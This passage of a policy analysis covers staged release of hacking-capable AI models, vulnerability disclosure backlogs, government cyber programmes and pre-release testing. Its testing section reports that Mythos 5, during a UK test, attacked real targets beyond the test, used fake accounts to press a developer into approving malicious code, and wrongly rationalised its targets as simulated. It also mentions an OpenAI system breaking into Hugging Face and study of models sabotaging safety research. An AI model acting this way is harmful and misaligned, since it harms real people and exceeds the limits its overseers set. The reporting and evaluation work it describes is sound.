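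Anthropic expanded its own scheme on 6 October and moved Glasswing members into the highest of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who qualifies. An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's attack-testing team must also provide evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and the company must confirm that it carries out background checks. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one. It has no target for the highest tier, where it reviews every application with the US government.

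| Programme and level | Work it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | authorised test attacks, writing exploits | organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations, up to 25 users each |
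| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | reviewing code, analysing malware, testing repairs | verified individuals and teams |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | authorised test attacks, including on live systems | selected defenders of critical infrastructure |

Both companies also set rules for account security, because someone who steals a verified account gets the relaxed safeguards with it. Anthropic requires customers to replace their programs' digital keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting such long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. It keeps records of what most members do with the models. Mass destruction of data, extortion and several other activities are forbidden in every tier.

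It isn't practical to verify every hospital or water company, and many of them have nobody who could use a hacking model anyway. In August, Anthropic added a way to reach them through security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give customers only a result, such as a list of flaws in their code with suggested patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers cannot type instructions to the model, so the products are much harder to use for attacks. This seems the most promising answer to the shortage of access, but it came more than four months after the first partners had started.

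### How later models came out

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced upgrades to both models on the same day, Fable for everyone and Mythos for organisations that apply, so the public no longer had to wait. Defenders still get a less restricted model, but they no longer get it weeks before the public gets any version. The stages have become a division between kinds of user, which depends entirely on the classifiers and has no stated end date.

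OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because the US government asked it to. Two White House offices wanted time to test the model's security, and in late June they asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners would get access at first. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance.

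OpenAI complied but said that this was not how it preferred to release models. After technical tests and talks with officials, it scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*), thirteen days after announcing the limited rollout. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official then denied having given OpenAI permission, saying that the company didn't need it. Two weeks may be enough for some testing, but it leaves defenders outside the first 20 partners almost no time to prepare.

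### Who is left out

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) points out that the first named Glasswing partners were mainly American technology companies and banks. Anthropic defends the selection by saying that these partners maintain software that billions of people use, so one repair can protect many organisations that never see the model. That is a good reason to start with Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for including a bank, which mostly protects itself and its customers. Repairs to widely used software also don't fix software that a small utility has commissioned for its own use, and Anthropic had few utilities in the programme until June.

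Security companies also have a commercial grievance. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against hackers, were partners from the first day. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Selective access also lets AI companies earn money from a model while withholding it from the public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering selling shares on the stock market at the time. This commercial motive gives a company a reason to keep a profitable restricted tier going after the danger that justified it has passed, though it doesn't show that the danger was invented.

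Countries without access face a larger problem. In early June, Chatham House noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and that the EU had been offered access, while most other governments and central banks had no access. The expansion to more than 15 countries, announced the day before the article appeared, still left many without it. Those countries do benefit from software fixes made elsewhere. A hospital in Kenya is safer when Microsoft fixes Windows, provided that it installs the patch. But a government that cannot examine the model has to rely on what Anthropic or the American or British government chooses to publish about the threat when it decides how urgently to prepare.

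A foreign partner can also lose access through no fault of its own. The US order in June barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models, and even close allies had no say in it. Earlier that month, Chatham House warned middle powers that aligning with one superpower would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It recommends that they share information about threats through the existing international network of AI institutes, form joint response teams, and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. These steps would help them prepare and bargain, but would not give them access to a model that an American company or the US government had decided to withhold.

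The remaining objection is that a private company decides who gets protection. OpenAI made a similar argument in April, writing that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company favours objective criteria and automatic identity checks. These reduce favouritism at the lower levels of access, but OpenAI still selected the users of its most permissive model. Anthropic's published criteria improve on the private choices it made in April. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. The company can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

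When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run such projects. That would answer the objection better than letting a single government choose. The White House, which had its own use of Mythos to protect, reportedly opposed adding more partners. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing its improvised reviews depended at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety. An independent body would need experts who can judge applicants quickly and a way to make companies accept its decisions. Eight months after the launch, Anthropic still runs the programme, and the US government helps choose members of the top tier.

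## Can defenders repair software in the time gained?

A head start helps only if it gives defenders enough time to repair the flaws they find and users enough time to install the repairs. About a month after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic concluded that progress in software security, previously limited by how fast people could find flaws, was now limited by how fast they could check, report and patch them.

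### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

The best-documented example is Anthropic's scan of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A Claude model reads a project's code and lists suspected flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a flaw and judges how severe it is. If the flaw is real and has no fix yet, a report goes to the project's maintainers.

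The maintainers check the report again, write a patch, make sure it doesn't break anything else and release a new version. They often also publish an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Projects that have built the code into their own products then have to adopt the new version, and every organisation that runs one of those products has to test and install the update.

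Someone who finds a software flaw normally keeps the details secret until a patch is ready, to avoid helping attackers. Under a long-standing convention, which Anthropic follows, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw. If a patch comes sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it.

### What happened to 23,019 suspected flaws

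By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 gives an estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming the reviewers had not started with the most convincing candidates.

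Anthropic separately estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, and that they had patched 75. These figures don't continue the earlier list, because the 530 were not all drawn from the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, so 175 of the 530 went out with only the model's own severity rating. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, and the 530 and 827 together make 1,357, which is more than 1,094.

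Maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Those 75 were about 1% of all 6,202 serious flaws, but maintainers had not yet heard of most of the others. Anthropic attributed the low share of patched reports partly to timing, since many reports were still well within the 90 days. It also expected to have missed some patches released without an advisory. But it acknowledged that several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

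Anthropic's public dashboard for the scan covers flaws of every severity (Anthropic, 2026). Its November figures can be compared with the figures for every severity that Anthropic (2026) published in May, but comparing them with the 530 and the 75 would be misleading.

| Flaws of every severity | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
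| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are duplicates, concern harmless bugs or are mistaken. Many of the reports were also recent, because Anthropic had greatly increased its reporting that autumn.

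*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, gives a much lower count of 217 repairs, with only 15 added since early September. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and has followed the project critically since April. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the discrepancy to how repairs were counted. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed". The 629 are the better measure of repair because they include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

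VulnCheck also distrusts Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of the checked findings were real, and it has better reason to. Reviewers had checked only about a sixth of the findings, and the percentage includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

### Why finding outran fixing

A model can search thousands of files at once, but people still make most of the decisions that follow. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to maintainers, mainly for lack of capacity. It had also sent them 3,225 that had not been checked externally. Maintainers had responded to 71% of all reports and patched 12%. Much of the delay therefore comes after maintainers read a report, when they must decide whether the flaw matters and how to change the code safely.

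Anthropic saves time by sending reports unchecked, but maintainers then have to spend time checking them. In May, Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described spending hours on five "confirmed" flaws that Mythos had found. One was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine. In late October, curl began requiring low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly, because there were too many to handle privately.

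Even when the reports are sound, many of the flaws still need attention. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026) describes the flood of reports as someone who packages other people's software for Gentoo, a version of Linux. Someone has to judge how important each flaw is, which often depends on how people use the software. Someone also has to judge whether a proposed fix would introduce new faults. When one project falls behind, those who depend on it have to take over some of its work.

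Companies repair their own code much faster. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These organisations pay people to do the work and don't have to persuade a volunteer elsewhere that a flaw matters. Money could narrow the difference, and in August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

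### Repair times and release delays

Anthropic wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably understates repair times across the whole backlog, because it can't include unfinished repairs, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws had no known patch yet.

Even two weeks is longer than some release delays. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Defenders who received either model on the first day could expect to finish only their quickest repairs before everyone else got it.

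Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before releasing Fable 5, which gave defenders more time, though not much. If a partner found a flaw on the first day, maintainers patched it in two weeks, and users then had the customary 45 days to install the patch, the process would end on day 59. If the flaw were found a week later, or the repair needed the full 90 days, the process would end after the release. If Fable 5's safeguards held, defenders had seven months until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, enough for two full 90-day periods.

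These sums assume that attackers learn nothing until the finder publishes. But patches to open-source code are public, and anyone can study the changes to work out what was wrong. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such clues into working exploits, so keeping the details secret protects users less than it did. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), attackers can use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw. In March, the security company Mandiant found that exploits came an average of seven days before patches.

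A related danger arises when maintainers fix the version they are working on but not the versions people have installed. Bressers (2026) discusses research on these "backport gaps" in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. The gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. An attacker who finds one has a public description of a flaw that users cannot patch.

Shortening the 90-day and 45-day disclosure deadlines would leave attackers less time to rediscover a flaw before users hear of it. It would also add pressure on maintainers who already cannot keep up, and give slow users less time to install patches. Delaying the model's release avoids this trade-off while attackers have nothing equally capable.

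### What governments have built

The United States, Britain and the EU each announced a programme in 2026 to help defenders keep up. Only the American programme was a new service already operating by the summer.

| Programme | Task | Money | Deadline | State of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Gold Eagle | collect and rank reports of flaws, coordinate patches | existing federal resources | 2 July 2026 | began work by 14 July |
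| UK: national cyber shield | develop AI that finds and repairs flaws on a national scale | no budget given at the announcement | no date given at the announcement | "laying the groundwork" when announced |
| EU: action plan | nine actions on access, testing, patching, computing power and skills | about €200 million for related research | five actions by the end of 2026, one in 2027 | published 7 July, carried out in stages |

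Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse that sorts reports of software vulnerabilities and passes them to the people who can act on them. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, twelve days late, and said it was already receiving and ranking flaws. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that Gold Eagle gathers reports generated with AI and sends selected ones to VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University through which people who find flaws coordinate repairs with software makers.

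Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate, because the law that shields them from some liability when they share threat information was then due to expire on 30 September. At the end of July, the government had not explained how companies could take part or how it would protect what they submitted.

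The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month after the launch disagreed about whether the country needed Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, thought private companies were already doing the job well. Instead, he wanted the government to rebuild the staff and partnerships of CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw value in an office that removed false and duplicate reports before they reached maintainers. But she said the team behind VINCE had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

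The strongest case for Gold Eagle is that it can help with the last step, installation. The government knows something about which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, so it can help operators choose which patches to install first. It can also tell them how to protect machines they cannot patch. Without a record of how long repairs took before Gold Eagle opened, it is hard to judge how well it does this, so Moussouris urged officials to establish one.

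Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced the national cyber shield in a speech in Glasgow after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that Jarvis asked AI companies to help develop technology that would repair software at machine speed, and called this "a generational endeavour". The government also announced £90 million over three years to help small and medium-sized businesses through existing schemes. A shield that takes a generation to build will not be ready within an adaptation window of a few months. The help for smaller businesses may do more in that time, because much of what they need is basic, such as installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

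The EU put more of its effort into repair. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes installing patches, once they exist, as the greater challenge. By the end of 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA is to start a trial in which companies and public bodies sponsor important open-source projects and lend them staff, AI models or tools. The Commission also plans a competition to develop AI that helps with every stage of repair. Other actions due by the end of 2026 include a guide to how AI companies should give European organisations access to restricted models, though the guide will not oblige companies to do so.

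The research money comes from existing EU programmes, and the open-source trial depends on volunteers to act as sponsors. Five of the nine actions are due in the last quarter of 2026, the same quarter that Kimi K3.1 Pro made hacking ability comparable to Mythos's available to anyone. Some of these measures will therefore help more with the next generation of models than with Mythos.

### Have attacks increased?

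The available figures do not clearly show whether attacks rose after capable models became public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the year before Jarvis's speech, twice as many as in the previous year. Attacks were already increasing before Mythos, so any later rise is harder to attribute to it.

*Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that American regulators faced questions in Congress on 1 December about the growing number of AI-powered attacks. A week earlier, an intruder had got into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches. Bracken gives no evidence that AI was involved in any of these breaches.

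By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 published CVEs crediting Anthropic with finding the flaw, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number of exploited flaws could equally mean that maintainers patched most of them before attackers could use them. The count also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners repaired privately, and any that attackers found themselves and used without anyone noticing.

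Better evidence would come from counts of successful break-ins before and after a model's release, sorted by whether the attacker used a new flaw, an old unpatched one or a stolen password. But victims often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

### A warning without the details

In early December 2026, US officials urged a faster switch away from some cryptography now in use because of unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's newly published work on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, 2026).

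Here officials held back knowledge instead of a model, and asked defenders to act without knowing exactly what was wrong. This can make sense when replacing the vulnerable part takes much longer than writing an ordinary patch. Organisations often have to change cryptography at both ends of a connection, and may first need to find out where they use it. Publishing the details at the start would give attackers a method before most of that work was done.

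The secrecy also makes it hard for an organisation to decide which systems to change first or how much to spend, because it cannot see the evidence and has to trust the officials. Skilled attackers can also learn from the warning that there is something to look for, so it may gain less time than the officials hope.

### Do defenders gain in the long run?

Anthropic expects powerful models to eventually favour defenders, because developers will use them to remove flaws before releasing software. One good reason to expect this is that developers can search their code before attackers see it. Each repair then takes an opportunity away from attackers, as long as each program has a limited number of serious flaws and different searchers tend to find the same ones.

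Anthropic's scan provides some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates among the findings and thinks other people will find and fix more of them as time passes. Curl may also be encouraging. If Mythos found little there because years of testing had removed most of the serious flaws, other programs could reach the same state.

Even after defenders repair the flaws one model finds, the next model may find more. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had fixed with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Developers also keep writing new code, increasingly with AI. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of its coding work. Defenders gain only if they remove flaws faster than developers add them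 and new models uncover them.

CSIS thinks AI could transform defence, but not automatically, because organisations would have to use it to repair software as well as to search it for flaws. The best results so far come from controlled tests and small trials. Until AI repair tools are in wide use, CSIS sees a serious risk that attackers will move faster than defenders. The European Commission likewise thinks that AI currently finds flaws faster than it helps to repair them, which favours attackers. A delay in release is most useful during this transition, provided that defenders use it to improve how they repair software as well as to fix known flaws.

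Extra time does not help defenders protect equipment that nobody updates. Water and electricity companies often rely on old industrial control systems, some of which need a specially written patch. The manufacturer may have stopped supporting the product, or the operator may be unable to shut it down long enough to install a patch. When maintainers patch newer versions of the same software, they can reveal to attackers a flaw that remains in the old one, so the operator may end up worse off.

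The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, can make future products safer by requiring manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. It does little for a pump controller installed fifteen years ago. The operator of that controller needs protection that does not depend on a patch, such as separating it from the internet, restricting who can log in and keeping records that reveal an intrusion. Trump's June order named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should get help, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). During a delay, many of them may benefit most from finding out which old machines an attacker can reach and disconnecting them.

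## What can outside testing before release find, and how long does it need?

Nobody can hold back a dangerous ability until someone has noticed it. Developers test their own models, but they have a stake in the result because a bad one can stop a launch, so governments and independent groups test some models too. These outside testers check what a model could help malicious users do, whether its safeguards work, and whether it does harmful things without being asked.

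### What testers look for, and what access they need

To measure a dangerous ability, testers give the model hard tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and count how many it completes. They need a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal would look like inability. They also need a lot of computing power. Britain's AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in its network tests. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the results, notes that the model would have kept improving with more tokens. A score like this shows the least a model can do, and an attacker who uses more computing power may get more out of it.

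Outside testers check safeguards by trying to get forbidden help from the model. They need the exact version customers will get, with every filter running. One successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that there is none. For example, AISI made progress against Fable 5's safeguards after Anthropic's paid attackers had failed.

Harmful behaviour is the hardest of these to test for, because testers have to create a situation in which a model prone to it would show it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and also examined whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real use. Such testers want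 to read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, since the same action can be a mistake or part of a plan.

### Ten working days with Mythos 5.1

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release to find out how much of AI research and development the model could do by itself. This matters because a model that speeds up AI research leaves everyone less time to prepare for the next model. Anthropic gave METR ten working days to send requests to the model and read its reasoning (METR, 2026).

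METR used that time to run a few tests. In one, called Sunlight, the model did open-ended research and wrote a report on it. Another was a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A third tested conceptual argument. But METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

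METR had reason to rely so much on the company, because it had already found that it could settle little with its own tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate research task, it chose poor measures of success. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests, and would have had to write harder tasks to do so.

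Testers therefore need time before they receive a model as well as afterwards. Writing a hard task and checking that it measures the right thing takes a long time, and the task can turn out to be too easy for a new model. Until the spring, no model had completed "Cooling Tower", the second of AISI's two simulated networks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, about a month after Anthropic had announced the model. Neither network had anyone defending it, and AISI expects that undefended networks will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

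### An investigation that took months

AISI, a British government organisation set up in 2023, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Its most revealing result of 2026 came from a test that went wrong.

In July, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses in public models and allowed internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used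 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

This was strong evidence of harmful behaviour, but it came a month after Anthropic had given the model to vetted customers. Explaining the behaviour took longer still. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and published its investigation 80 days later, on 23 October. The investigators rebuilt the original test as a simulation, varied it, and questioned the model about what it was allowed to attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often persuaded itself, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less markedly.

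The incident also reduced how much testing AISI could do. The institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and it resumed most testing only around 1 October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). METR published its summary of Mythos 5.1 in the middle of that pause. A government that made release depend on one institute's tests would have to decide what happens when the institute cannot run them.

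| What testers examine | Access they need | How long it took in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | a version that doesn't refuse, and ample computing power | 10 working days of access for METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 |
| Safeguards | the model as customers will get it | more than 1,000 hours of attempts on Fable 5 |
| Harmful behaviour | the model's reasoning, and realistic situations to put it in | 80 days from AISI's disclosure to its full investigation |

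In two to four weeks, outside testers can therefore estimate roughly how capable a model is and find obvious faults in its safeguards. They probably need longer to explain any strange behaviour they notice.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the main American rule on pre-release testing. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not require tests for biological weapons or for harmful behaviour by the model itself.

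Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Officials must accept conditions that protect the company's secrets.

The 30 days come before the limited release to partners, so the public could wait much longer than that. If a company gave officials the full 30 days and then gave partners 63 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, the public would get the model 93 days after the government did. But 30 days is only a maximum. A company could give officials a week or no early access at all, and it doesn't have to give partners a head start.

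The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. If a covered model does alarmingly well on the NSA's tests, officials can warn the company, prepare defences or ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6 that month, but they would need another legal power to stop the release. TechTarget questions how voluntary the arrangement will be for companies that want federal contracts, since those companies have a reason to please the officials who ask for access.

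Keeping the tests classified stops developers from training models to pass them and attackers from learning what the government fears most. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible, and a company might not learn exactly why its model is covered. The order lets officials share results with developers where appropriate.

The executive order gives CAISI, America's civilian testing body, a limited role. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which officials need only consult. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the signed order routes this consultation through the Secretary of Commerce, whereas the May draft had officials consult the institute's director directly. Google and Microsoft had agreed to government testing in May, before the order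 was signed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

### Why 90 days became 30

The draft order that circulated in May allowed the government up to 90 days for its review. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) recounts that the White House invited leading AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributes the delay to objections from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. BGR reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026) cites the Council on Foreign Relations for another explanation, that officials feared a long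 review would weaken the United States against China.

These explanations are compatible, since companies that disliked the wait could point to China. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman who described the final order as a way to "balance innovation and security". Thirty days is between what the draft allowed and what the industry wanted, and nobody seems to have based it on how long the tests take. It is long enough to run a set of hacking tests that the government has already built, but it would have been too short for an investigation like AISI's, which would barely have fitted into 90 days.

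The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework. On 4 August, officials went through a draft at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the details would go only to selected companies that might take part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described complaints from smaller laboratories, which had not been given the rules. A small laboratory that doesn't know the threshold cannot tell whether its next model will cross it and cannot plan a launch around a review.

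The secrecy also makes it hard to tell which models have gone through the framework. The best-known government review, of GPT-5.6, ended in July, before the framework existed. Officials may have examined later models such as GPT-6 Astra under the new rules, but without public results, outsiders can't tell whether any reviews found anything or delayed a release. The government could keep its test questions classified and still publish the name of each model it reviewed, how many days the review took and whether the company changed anything.

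### Britain, the EU and tests that block a release

British testing is also voluntary. Companies give AISI access because they want its expertise or its good opinion, and AISI cannot stop a launch. It publishes much more than the American government, so rivals, customers and foreign governments can read what it found. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, for example, reported that the model was a step up from earlier ones. That publicity gives a company some reason to fix a fault before release.

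The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by attacking their safeguards. Developers must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer remains responsible for the tests, although a voluntary code for showing compliance calls for outside evaluators in many cases. No official has to approve the results before the model goes on sale.

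The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than ten trillion trillion operations to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took more than six times that many, while Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 in ability, took fewer than the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models by other criteria, but it has to notice them first. A threshold based on measured ability, like the NSA's, avoids this problem but requires testing many more models.

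In June 2026 Amodei proposed a stronger rule that would block the release of any model that failed the tests. This would fix the main weakness of the American and British arrangements, which let a company release a model despite bad results. The five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November also include testing, auditing, mandatory risk assessments and embedded evaluators.

Such a rule would need a way to treat results that are neither a pass nor a fail. METR, for example, could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 can do. Counting that result as a pass would make approval easiest for the models that are hardest to measure, while counting it as a fail would make a company wait because the testers lacked hard enough tests. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking the company to prove that its safeguards suffice even if the model is more capable than the tests show,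 but someone would still have to judge the proof. The rule would also give officials power over valuable products, and the White House's reported resistance to expanding Project Glasswing suggests that officials would not always use that power for safety alone. Large developers that already pay for extensive testing, such as Anthropic, would find it easier to comply than smaller rivals would.

### The White House Accord

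On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for in companies that train and offer frontier models:

1. Controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
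2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company repairs the faults they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from everyone involved in the first three and makes sure the company acts.

The accord covers training as well as tests of finished models, and it lets bad news reach directors who do not run the laboratory. But each company picks its own auditor, and the accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that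 it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Evaluators inside the company

On the day of the accord, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing the finished model comes too late for some of the worst risks. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face was still in development, and a dangerous model could sabotage its successor before anyone outside the company had seen either. Many risks also depend on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, and testing the model won't reveal those practices. Apollo stood to gain from the idea because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument well.

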